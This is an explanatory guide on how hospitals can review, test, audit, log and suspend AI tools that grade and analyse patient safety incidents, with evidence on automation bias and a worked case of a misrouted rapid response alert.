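People usually still do better with AI than without it. The physicians in the dermatology study raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published research, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI reported positive results. But people can do well on average and still do poorly when the AI is wrong, and those cases are the reason for requiring review.

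One trial in everyday care found no sign that physicians simply adopt what AI writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. The comparison did not test whether the physicians would notice an error.

### Evidence from patient safety work

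The study closest to incident review is *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). It describes a reporting screen on which software suggests the two most likely categories for an incident and highlights the words that most influenced its suggestions. The person filing the report then chooses a category. The researchers built only a mock-up, which no hospital staff used, so they have no figures on how often people would catch a wrong suggestion. They call for research on whether such a screen would cause automation bias.

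Two graduate students read 126 reports from maternity units and checked whether any of the words the software highlighted in each report were relevant to the category it chose. The software was right in 84% of the reports with a relevant highlighted word and 52% of the others, so the absence of one is a useful warning. But 15 of the software's 31 mistakes came with at least one relevant word. In one of its mistakes, it highlighted "pitocin" (a drug) and "pump", and filed an equipment problem under medication. A reviewer who glanced at those words would probably have agreed with that category.

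The nearest evidence on draft causes comes from the physicists who scored AI analyses for Wang and colleagues. About a fifth of the time, two physicists disagreed on whether an analysis contained invented information, so at least one of them was wrong. Reviewers with a queue to clear may do worse than these physicists, who were assessing the text for a study.

The clinical results probably apply best to harm grades and category labels, which one person checks quickly against a short text with the AI's answer already on the screen. An investigation team is more likely to catch an error in a draft cause if it has gathered evidence the AI lacked and has several weeks to discuss it. In the morphine case, a team that had seen the pump's log and spoken to the nurse would have found it hard to accept "nurse misprogrammed pump" as the whole explanation. Nobody has measured the size of this advantage,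 and a team that reads the draft before it interviews anyone could lose part of it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who read a draft first tend to start from its answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Apparent evidence can make the draft harder to reject. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When the model was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer.

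These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But the explanation is plausible, because a source can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. Similarly, an AI tool could quote "Pump found running at 20" from the morphine report as evidence that the nurse misprogrammed the pump. The quotation would be accurate and relevant but would not show why the nurse made that entry.

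Fluent writing may have a similar effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how language models handle causal claims, states that fluent explanations add to an output's credibility. *Augmentation or erosion* also calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly.

Omissions are a separate problem because there is no text for the reviewer to question. Ratwani's centre has found that AI tools that write up consultations leave out critical information and also add things that do not belong.

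A South Korean comparison of emergency discharge notes suggests that editing does little to restore missing information. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, notes that physicians produced with the AI's help scored 4.23, and notes written without AI scored 4.03. The difference between the drafts and the assisted notes is small, but if physicians had filled gaps in the drafts, the assisted notes should have scored higher. In incident review, someone who checks only whether each sentence of a summary is true will not notice omissions.

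Rare errors also give reviewers little practice. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong about once in 44 observations, so a person could have accepted every prediction and been right 98% of the time. Trials that plant errors in 30% or 50% of outputs may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. But trials could instead understate how often reviewers catch errors, because physicians may take more care with a real patient than with a written case.

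*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts in an experiment relied more on AI suggestions when short of time, although automation bias did not occur more often. Professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. Experience also helped in the mammogram study, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

People also defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a particular problem for root cause analysis. A specialist can check a category label by reading a few lines, but checking a cause may require interviews and an equipment test. A busy reviewer is therefore most tempted to approve the draft cause, the output that most needs checking.

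### When people and AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer can catch an AI error only in a case they would have judged correctly themselves. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how often clinicians are right when the AI is wrong before it adopts a clinical AI tool. Clinicians and the AI would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would compare both sets of answers with an agreed standard. The table shows their hypothetical example, converted to cases per 1,000.

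| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The AI is wrong in 75 cases. A clinician judging independently would be right in 60 of them, so review could correct at most 60. In the other 15, the clinician would also be wrong and may well agree with the AI. If the clinician's errors were unrelated to the AI's, both would be wrong in only about seven cases.

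Automation bias makes this worse. If clinicians kept their correct answers as often as the physicians in the dermatology study did (65% of the time), they would correct about 39 of the 60 errors and accept the other 21. The number of cases in which both the clinician and the AI end up wrong would rise from 15 to 36, with no change in the clinicians' knowledge or the AI's accuracy.

The same arithmetic shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide when choosing a second check. In the table, the AI is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it could alert the clinician to most of those mistakes. Suppose another tool is also wrong in 75 cases, but the clinician is wrong in 60 of them too. Both tools would be 92.5% accurate, but the second could alert the clinician to only 35 of the 95 mistakes.

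Real data also show considerable overlap between human and AI errors. In the lung pathology trial, the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 observations. The pathologist's unaided diagnosis had already been wrong in 81 of them, and the pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 12. Pathologists also corrected 477 of their own wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions, which shows how much AI can help when its errors differ from theirs.

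*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was also wrong. This much overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the physicians were right in 37% to 64% of cases, depending on complexity. Some cases are hard, or the available information points to the wrong answer.

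A person may still be a better check on a language model than another model. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other models' errors. They suggest sending disagreements between a clinician and an AI tool to a second, uninvolved clinician rather than automatically siding with either.

When an AI tool and a human reviewer make the same error in incident review, the most likely cause is the report they both read. The four-line report of the morphine overdose doesn't mention that the pumps were borrowed, so a second officer who reads only that report will miss this, just as the AI tool and the first officer did. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the pump's log or a phone call to the ward.

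### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics argue that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the US scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. He argued that agencies can still justify adopting a flawed tool by promising that a person will check it. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green's work as evidence that oversight often becomes a matter of procedure.

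A hospital could easily make this mistake. Suppose it passes over a tool that misgrades 5% of incident reports for a cheaper one that misgrades 10%, because a specialist will review every grade. If the specialist catches a quarter of the errors, as in Ratwani's example, 7.5% of reports still end up with the wrong grade. The hospital would have done better to buy the more accurate tool, even with no review.

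The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned with who takes the blame. Her term "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 paper of that name, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, people blame the nearest person, who may have had little control over it. A patient safety officer with 36 seconds to review each output would be in this position. If the officer approved a "minor" grade for a severe overdose, the record would show the officer's name and decision but not the queue of outputs awaiting review.

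The rule that every human error needs a preceding cause should also apply to a reviewer's errors. If an officer missed a wrong grade, the cause might be a long queue or a screen that showed the AI's grade before the report. A hospital that disciplines the officer but leaves the queue unchanged makes the same mistake as one that blames a nurse for an error without addressing its cause.

ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that having a human in the loop can become superficial. A person stays nominally responsible for a decision that the AI system has already shaped or settled. The problem grows as AI agents take actions themselves, because they can displace the points at which someone would normally have exercised judgement.

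ai@cam still argues that accountability "cannot be automated" and that a person must keep meaningful authority. If nobody reviews a decision not to investigate, a family that later asks for the reason can get only the tool's output. Hospital executives would still be legally accountable, without knowing anything about the case. To protect human judgement, ai@cam recommends policies, evidence requirements and limits on what AI may do.

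Defenders of review can also point out that its quality varies and that hospitals can measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The discharge trial shows that a hospital can find out which errors reviewers miss by comparing the AI's drafts with the final documents. Doctors in the trial caught most of the invented statements, and the researchers identified a weakness that the hospital could address, for instance by preventing the model from expanding abbreviations.

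Green's own proposal is compatible with this reply. He wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and then to get public approval. A hospital does not need a public vote on a tool for sorting incident reports, but it should accept the burden of proof. Until it has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, it should assume they catch few, and choose and limit its tools accordingly.

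### Which remedies have evidence

The most common recommendation is that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security, cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. A newer randomised trial with 70 US physicians, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. Physicians who used AI from the start scored 85% on written cases, and those who judged first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians' unaided answers scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that used AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the group that judged first.

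The researchers planted no errors, however, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial therefore does not show whether judging first helps people catch a wrong output. The dermatology study suggests that judging first is not enough. All of its physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions in which the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, and such a group might have done even worse.

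A better reason for judging first is that it makes disagreement visible. If a safety officer records "severe" before the tool shows "minor", the hospital can have someone else examine the case. It can also count how often officers change their minds and whether they were right to do so. The extra time may be modest. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a statistically significant difference. The average was 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions.

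Warnings about particular outputs have the most direct support. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional ChatGPT advice that contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and average rating from three language models of different families for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

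Because the physicians received both kinds of information together, the trial cannot show which of them helped. The interval is compatible with anything from a slight to a large benefit. The traffic light depends on the other models recognising the error. If they make the same error, a green light on a wrong answer could reassure the reviewer, much as an apparently supportive citation did in the dermatology study.

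Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2023 randomised study of overreliance on incorrect AI advice, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps, which mark the parts of a scan that influenced the AI, made radiologists quicker to defer to its diagnoses, whether right or wrong. They also cite a study in which citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked them at random.

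*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations do seem to help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link from "dose: 20 mL/hour" to the line in the incident report makes checking easy, because the reviewer can confirm the number at a glance. A paragraph explaining why fatigue caused the overdose does not, because the reviewer would have to investigate the fatigue to know whether the explanation is true.

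The evidence for general training is weak. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had completed the 20-hour course, which may have prevented some errors, but many remained. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques for questioning one's first impression, did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Neither trial tested training on a particular tool's known errors, such as expanding abbreviations wrongly. Such training is inexpensive and sensible, but a hospital would have to test whether its own reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

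## Carrying out, recording and testing the review

In the procedure below, the reviewer checks an AI draft against its sources and looks for evidence missing from it. The procedure suits outputs that need full review, especially draft causes. It is good practice, but no law or accreditor prescribes it.

### The procedure

1. Label the output. The software marks the text as an unreviewed AI draft, and the label stays with it when someone copies or prints it.
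2. Record a first view. Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads the original report and notes what probably happened, how serious it was and what evidence would settle it.
3. Trace each claim. The reviewer opens the source for every statement and marks the statement as supported, contradicted or without a source.
4. List what the draft lacks. The reviewer notes which people, records, equipment and times it does not cover.
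5. Gather the missing evidence.
6. Decide on each claim. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it and gives a reason.
7. Adopt the finding. The person or panel with the authority to do so adopts the final wording and signs it.

One person can often do all this in ten minutes for a harm grade, but gathering the evidence to review the cause of a serious event means carrying out the investigation itself.

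Some hospitals already have rules on labelling. UNMC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), which covers the University of Nebraska Medical Center and its partner hospitals, bars decision-support systems from presenting outputs as authoritative without sources or explanatory context. The reviewer's first view is useful mainly for showing disagreement with the tool, since the evidence that it prevents errors is mixed.

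A proposed cause usually contains at least two claims, a fact and a link between that fact and the event. If a draft reads "the ward was one nurse short, which delayed the call for help", the reviewer can confirm the shortage from the staff rota, but not the delay. The reviewer should mark the two claims separately.

Tracing a summary's claims back to its source does not reveal omissions. As Naito points out, a summary that contains only statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out. He cites research on AI summaries of clinical documents in which omissions (3.45% of cases) were more than twice as common as invented content (1.47%).

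Other AI tools can give limited help with this step. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have raised many baseless objections.

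A checklist helps reviewers look for things that an AI output does not show. *Development and validation of a checklist* tested one on physicists reviewing automatically generated radiotherapy plans. The share who noticed that a plan's dose was too high or too low was 25% without the checklist and 75% with it. Experience still mattered, because all the physicists with a checklist noticed a mismatch between the planned coverage and the prescription, but only 17% of the trainees did.

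For incident analysis, useful questions include:

- Who took part in the event but has not given an account?
- Who should have received a message, and did they?
- Which equipment and software did staff use?
- What had changed in the weeks before?
- What do staff on other wards or shifts do in the same situation?

### A delayed response to a deteriorating patient

In a second hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man with pneumonia is on a medical ward. Nurses enter his vital signs into software that calculates an early warning score, a number that rises as a patient's condition worsens. At a score of 7 or more, the software alerts the rapid response team, which treats patients outside intensive care who suddenly get worse. The team should arrive within 15 minutes. One night it takes more than an hour, and the man spends six days in intensive care before he recovers.

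The incident report reads: "Patient found very breathless at 02:40. Rapid response team phoned 03:05, arrived 03:12. To intensive care. Ward one nurse short." An AI tool receives this report and the hospital's policy on calling for help, and drafts an analysis with four proposed causes:

- Nobody checked the patient's vital signs until 02:40, so the ward recognised the problem late.
- The nurse was tired after several night shifts and was slow to call.
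- The ward was one nurse short, which delayed the call.
- The policy does not state how long a nurse should wait for the team before phoning, which made a late call more likely.

Before opening the draft, the leader of the investigation team wrote that either the ward had noticed late or the rapid response team had arrived late, and that she needed the vital signs chart and accounts from both the ward and the team. When she reviews the draft, she sees that all four proposed causes concern the ward and that nothing in it comes from the rapid response team.

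The chart has a full set of vital signs at 02:10, with a score of 8. The software's log lists alerts as "sent" at 02:10 and 02:40, but the doctor who led the rapid response team that night received neither. An IT technician finds that the hospital replaced the team's phones nine days before the event and that nobody updated the number in the alert software. The technician sends a test alert, and it goes to the old phone, which is still on and in a drawer.

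The investigation leader has the number corrected that afternoon, because other patients are at risk and the repair does not depend on the rest of the analysis. The team then checks other wards and finds that six of their alerts went to the old phone in the same nine days. Each time, a nurse had also phoned, so help arrived promptly and nobody noticed the fault. This supports the causal claim, because help came on time when nurses did not rely on the alert.

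The nurse explains that the alert normally brings the team, so phoning seemed unnecessary. The nurse gave the patient oxygen, went to help someone else and came back at 02:40. The table shows what the investigation team decided.

| Claim | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked vital signs until 02:40 | The chart has a full set at 02:10 | Reject: the record contradicts it |
| Tiredness slowed the nurse | It was the nurse's second night; the nurse does not recall being unusually tired | Reject: unsupported, though not disproved |
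| The staff shortage delayed the call | The rota confirms the shortage; the nurse was covering extra patients from 02:15 to 02:40 | Change: the shortage delayed the nurse in noticing that nobody had come |
| The policy sets no waiting time | The policy has no limit; three nurses each give a different one | Accept |
| Missing from the draft | Both alerts went to a phone the team no longer used | Add as the main cause |

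The final statement reads: "The hospital replaced the rapid response team's phones without updating the alert software, so alerts went to an unused phone, which increased the likelihood of a late response."

The draft was useful because it showed the gap in the policy on the first day. But if the hospital had adopted it as written, managers would have blamed a nurse for skipping a check that the nurse had done, and every ward's alerts would have kept going to the drawer.

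### The review record

A review record lets someone who was not there see what the AI tool produced, what people did with it and why. This is the completed record for the case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Delayed response, medical ward, 4 May |
| AI output | Draft analysis with four proposed causes; original text saved unchanged |
| Tool and version | Incident drafting tool 3.1; exact model version copied from the tool's log |
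| Time of run | 5 May, 09:14, requested by the patient safety office |
| Inputs | Incident report; policy on calling for help. Not supplied: vital signs chart, rota, alert log |
| Reviewer of record | R. Hale, investigation leader; no part in the event |
| First view | Ward noticed late or team came late; need the chart and both accounts |
| Evidence consulted | Chart, rota, policy, alert log, phone replacement order, test alert; interviews with the nurse, two colleagues and the rapid response doctor |
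| Changes | One cause accepted, one changed, two rejected, one added; reasons attached |
| Left open | Whether tiredness played a part |
| Time spent | 70 minutes on the draft; 11 hours on evidence and interviews; one two-hour meeting of five people |
| Adopter | Investigation team, 28 May, unanimous; chief medical officer approved the actions on 1 June |

Software can fill in much of this. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a standard called MedLog, in which each use of a model creates a record with the time, an identifier, the model and its version, the person or process that called it, and the inputs. If an input is too large to store, the record contains a reference for retrieving it later. A hospital can ask its vendor for these fields even if the vendor has not adopted the standard.

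The list of inputs the tool was not given is easy to leave out, but it helps a later reader most. It shows why the draft was wrong about the vital signs and suggests giving the tool the chart next time. Keeping the original draft also matters, because people can see which errors reviewers catch only by comparing it with the final version.

People can fill in such a record without having done the review. A hospital can check some entries against its record system's access logs, which show whether the reviewer opened the chart. A harm grade needs only a one-line record of the AI's grade, the reviewer's grade, the reason, the reviewer's name and the time.

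### Software settings that enforce the procedure

A written policy can require staff to review AI output before acting on it, as UNMC's does, and software can make it hard to act without that review. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* shows why such software helps even when reviewers are attentive. Five radiation therapists checked CT scans, some with planted problems, before approving them for treatment planning. Four caught every problem and responded correctly. The fifth described every problem aloud and understood the danger but, distracted by the surroundings, approved all the scans anyway.

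| Setting | What it prevents | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tool's account has no permission to close, merge or downgrade a report | Automatic closing of cases | Try to close a test report from that account |
| The finding field starts empty and rejects text copied from an unreviewed draft | A draft cause becoming the finding by default | Create a draft, then try to paste it into the field |
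| Each claim needs its own decision and reason, with no "approve all" button | Bulk approval | Select 20 drafts and try to approve them together |
| The draft stays hidden until the reviewer saves a first view | A first view written to match the draft | Try to open the draft early |
| The reviewer cannot accept a claim they have marked as contradicted or without a source | Approving a known error through distraction | Mark a claim as contradicted, then try to accept it |

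The hospital should set these limits through account permissions. Hiding a button on the screen is not enough, because a tool connected directly to the database can bypass the screen. An AI agent that works through a staff member's login can do whatever that person can do, including closing cases, so it should have its own account.

Staff can get round some of these settings, for example by retyping a draft cause instead of pasting it, or by giving "agreed" as the reason for every decision. Too many compulsory fields will also encourage meaningless entries, so a hospital should require the full set only for outputs that need full review.

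### Planting known errors

A hospital can require a qualified person to look at every output and still not know how many errors that person catches. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient safety non-profit ECRI, made this point about AI-assisted reading of X-rays in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The most direct way to find out is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

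Real weapons are rare in hand luggage, so many airports test security officers with software that adds images of weapons to some X-ray pictures of bags. The officer gets immediate feedback, and the airport learns what share of these images each officer detects. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. EU rules require officers at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

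A hospital can adapt the method using closed cases in which it knows the cause. It has the AI tool draft an analysis of each case, checks the draft and inserts errors of the kinds the tool has made before, such as a wrong time, an unsupported cause or an omission. It then adds the drafts to the reviewers' normal queue with a hidden marker that stops them from affecting real work. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, and should see the inserted errors as soon as they submit their review. Nobody should insert an error in a live investigation, where it could reach a family.

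The planted errors have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and about a third of such images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People who learn to recognise the test items can score well without getting better at finding real threats.

The test also needs correct drafts, because without them a reviewer who wrongly flags good work can look perfect. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated radiotherapy plans. The researchers had entered a wrong prescription, a wrong safety margin around the treatment area, or both, in five of the plans. Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught every margin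 error but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans with correct margins.

The physicists were better at catching prescription errors and never flagged a correct prescription. The paper reports a detection rate of 80%, but its detailed results (four of five physicists in one round and three of five in the next) suggest about 70%. The errors came from human data entry in an automated process, not from an AI model, but reviewers of AI output face a similar task when a finished plan looks right.

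Small tests give imprecise results. If a hospital's reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors (90%), the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 68% to 99%.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

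A score of 18 out of 20 is therefore not enough for a hospital to be confident that its reviewers catch at least 80% of errors. The calculation also assumes that each error is an independent test. If four reviewers shared the 20 errors, one of them may have missed both of the errors that were not caught. Results for a single kind of error are even less certain. For example, if reviewers caught three of five omissions, the interval for omissions runs from 15% to 95%. Hospitals should combine results from several rounds before drawing conclusions about one person or one kind of error.

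Reviewers can score low without being careless. According to *Clinical physicists' perceptions of weekly chart checks*, earlier studies found that routine checks of radiotherapy charts catch between 43% and 63% of errors. Physicists in the study by Court and colleagues discussed possible remedies and expected safe default values and warnings during data entry to work best. They ranked user training and instruction manuals last, though nobody has tested this ranking.

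Each round should include new kinds of error. One of the physicists who had ignored margins started to flag them after learning they were an issue, so a round that repeated the same errors would partly measure memory.

### Auditing accepted outputs

Planted errors test the reviewers, while an audit of accepted outputs tests the reviewers and the AI tool together by looking for real errors that remain after review. The auditor should be someone who did not review the output, and should reach their own answer from the source before seeing the accepted one.

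If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a hospital that accepts 12,000 harm grades a year, that would be 360 wrong grades. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs audited, so finding no errors in 300 outputs lowers it to about 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule for drug trials in which nobody has had a particular side effect.

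*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the exact formula for this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), where k is the number of clean audits. For 100 clean audits, the limit is 2.95%.

Both formulas assume that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only three-quarters of them, 100 audits that find no errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. The hospital can estimate the share of errors that auditors catch by giving them planted errors too.

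A hospital could also use clean audits to justify checking less. Lijo works out when checking stops being worthwhile in an example where an error takes about five minutes to find and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up ten hours later. Under these assumptions, a person should stop checking only when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and showing that takes 352 clean audits in a row.

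A hospital can lose far more than ten hours to a wrong finding about a serious event. If it loses 100, the same formulas require about 3,600 clean audits. A hospital that completes 36 investigations a year would need 100 years to reach that number, so it cannot realistically show that draft causes need no review. Category labels number in the thousands each year and their errors waste little time, so the hospital could find out within months whether they need review.

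### What acceptance rates and review times show

Dashboards often display how many AI outputs reviewers accept and how long each review takes because software records both automatically, but neither figure measures the quality of review.

Suppose reviewers accept 95% of a tool's harm grades. The tool may be wrong 5% of the time, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 20% of the time, with reviewers catching a quarter of the errors. In the second case, 15 of every 95 accepted grades are wrong. Only planted errors or an audit can distinguish between the two cases.

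The acceptance rate is more useful for spotting changes over time and differences between reviewers. If the rate jumps from 85% to 97% in a month with no new version of the tool, reviewers may be short of time. If one reviewer accepts nearly everything and a colleague with similar cases accepts 80%, somebody should look at a sample of both reviewers' decisions.

Review times can show that a review was too short. Nobody can check a two-page draft against a chart, a rota and a policy in 40 seconds. A long review may still be poor, since the recorded time may include interruptions such as a phone call.

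Managers should be careful about treating shorter reviews as a gain in efficiency. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied with it and finishes in six. The second review is 28 minutes shorter, but it leaves the two errors for someone else to deal with.

Reviewers' beliefs about a tool may matter as much as the tool itself. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed drafts written by AI. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment did not involve people, who may behave differently, but it is a good reason not to give reviewers a vendor's accuracy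 figure unless the hospital has confirmed it on its own reports.

### When to suspend the tool

Before a hospital starts using an AI tool, it should decide what would make it stop, because staff may depend on the tool by the time something goes wrong. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper on clinical AI (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends setting safety thresholds in advance, naming the people responsible and planning how work will continue without the tool. The conditions below apply that advice to incident analysis. The numbers are suggestions, and each hospital should set its own.

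| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff close or downgrade a report of severe harm because of an AI output | Suspend that use the same day; have people reread the reports it graded low since the last clean audit |
| An audit finds three or more errors in 100 accepted outputs | Suspend that use until someone finds the cause |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 16 of 20 planted errors | Add a second reviewer or stop producing drafts until a retest |
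| A report closes, or a draft cause becomes a finding, without a named person's decision | Suspend the tool until staff have retested the settings |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Run the new version in the background until it passes the tests |
| Reviews need more hours than staff have | Switch off the least useful outputs |

Any threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. If three or more errors in 100 lead to suspension, a tool with a true error rate of 1% would be suspended after about 8% of audits, and one with a rate of 5% would remain in use after about 12%. A stricter limit would suspend more good tools as well as more bad ones.

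The hospital also has to decide who can take each of the three actions that Health Data Management distinguishes: overriding one output, suspending a tool across a unit and deciding that it is safe to use again. For incident analysis, any reviewer should be able to override an output, and the patient safety officer should be able to suspend a tool without waiting for a meeting. Somebody other than the tool's owner should approve its return to use. At UNMC, an AI oversight committee reviews serious concerns and can require a temporary suspension.

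Before a tool returns to use, staff should test it on the cases it got wrong and on new ones, since a fix may work only for the examples that prompted it. Kellogg and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance who will diagnose a decline in performance. They also want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI, because people who lose the skill will find it hard to take a tool offline. A safety office could grade one day's reports by hand each month, which would also produce grades to compare with the tool's.

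### Reporting errors made by AI

The AI draft in the deterioration case wrongly stated that nobody had checked the patient until 02:40. The reviewer caught the error, but it could have denied the nurse a fair hearing and left the phone fault unfixed. The hospital should record the error as a near miss in its own incident system, as Joint Commission and CHAI advise.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its event reporting form. When someone uses the flag, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the usual review, according to Joyce and colleagues. The clinician records the severity, the root cause, the remedy and the potential for harm, even if no harm occurred. The people responsible for the tool take part, but the reviewers "make their own determination", Duke's Nicoleta Economou told Healthcare Innovation. Concerns that are not safety events, such as a confusing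 screen, go to a separate central list.

A flag on the reporting form works only if staff realise that AI played a part. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, which has a similar option on its form, calls it a "weak solution" because staff may blame something else. The problem is greater when AI is used in incident analysis, because the nurse who filed a report will rarely learn that a tool graded it too low. Auditors should therefore file a report themselves whenever they find a consequential AI error.

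The hospital should also tell the vendor, which may be able to correct the fault for every customer. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest sending de-identified details to a patient safety organisation. They also suggest using the FDA's reporting routes if the tool is a regulated device, though most incident analysis tools are not.

Another channel is ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which is free and confidential and has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. On 25 August, ECRI (2026) announced that it had widened the network to cover suspected AI errors in "clinical or operational use", including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Most of ECRI's examples are clinical, such as tools that write up consultations, but a wrong harm grade or an invented cause also appears to fit that wording.

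ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they notify the manufacturer and may publish a warning, as ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* explains. Schabacker said the first AI reports had begun to arrive by November. Reporting to ECRI is voluntary and does not replace reports required by state or federal law. The network is separate from the patient safety organisation that ECRI helps run, so a hospital should check the legal position before sending protected material.

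Hospitals often do not know whether their AI tools have made errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. A hospital that keeps review records can tell whether its tools have made errors and can report them in a form others can use. Such a report gives the tool and version, the inputs, the wrong text, whether anyone acted on it, and the evidence that disproved it.
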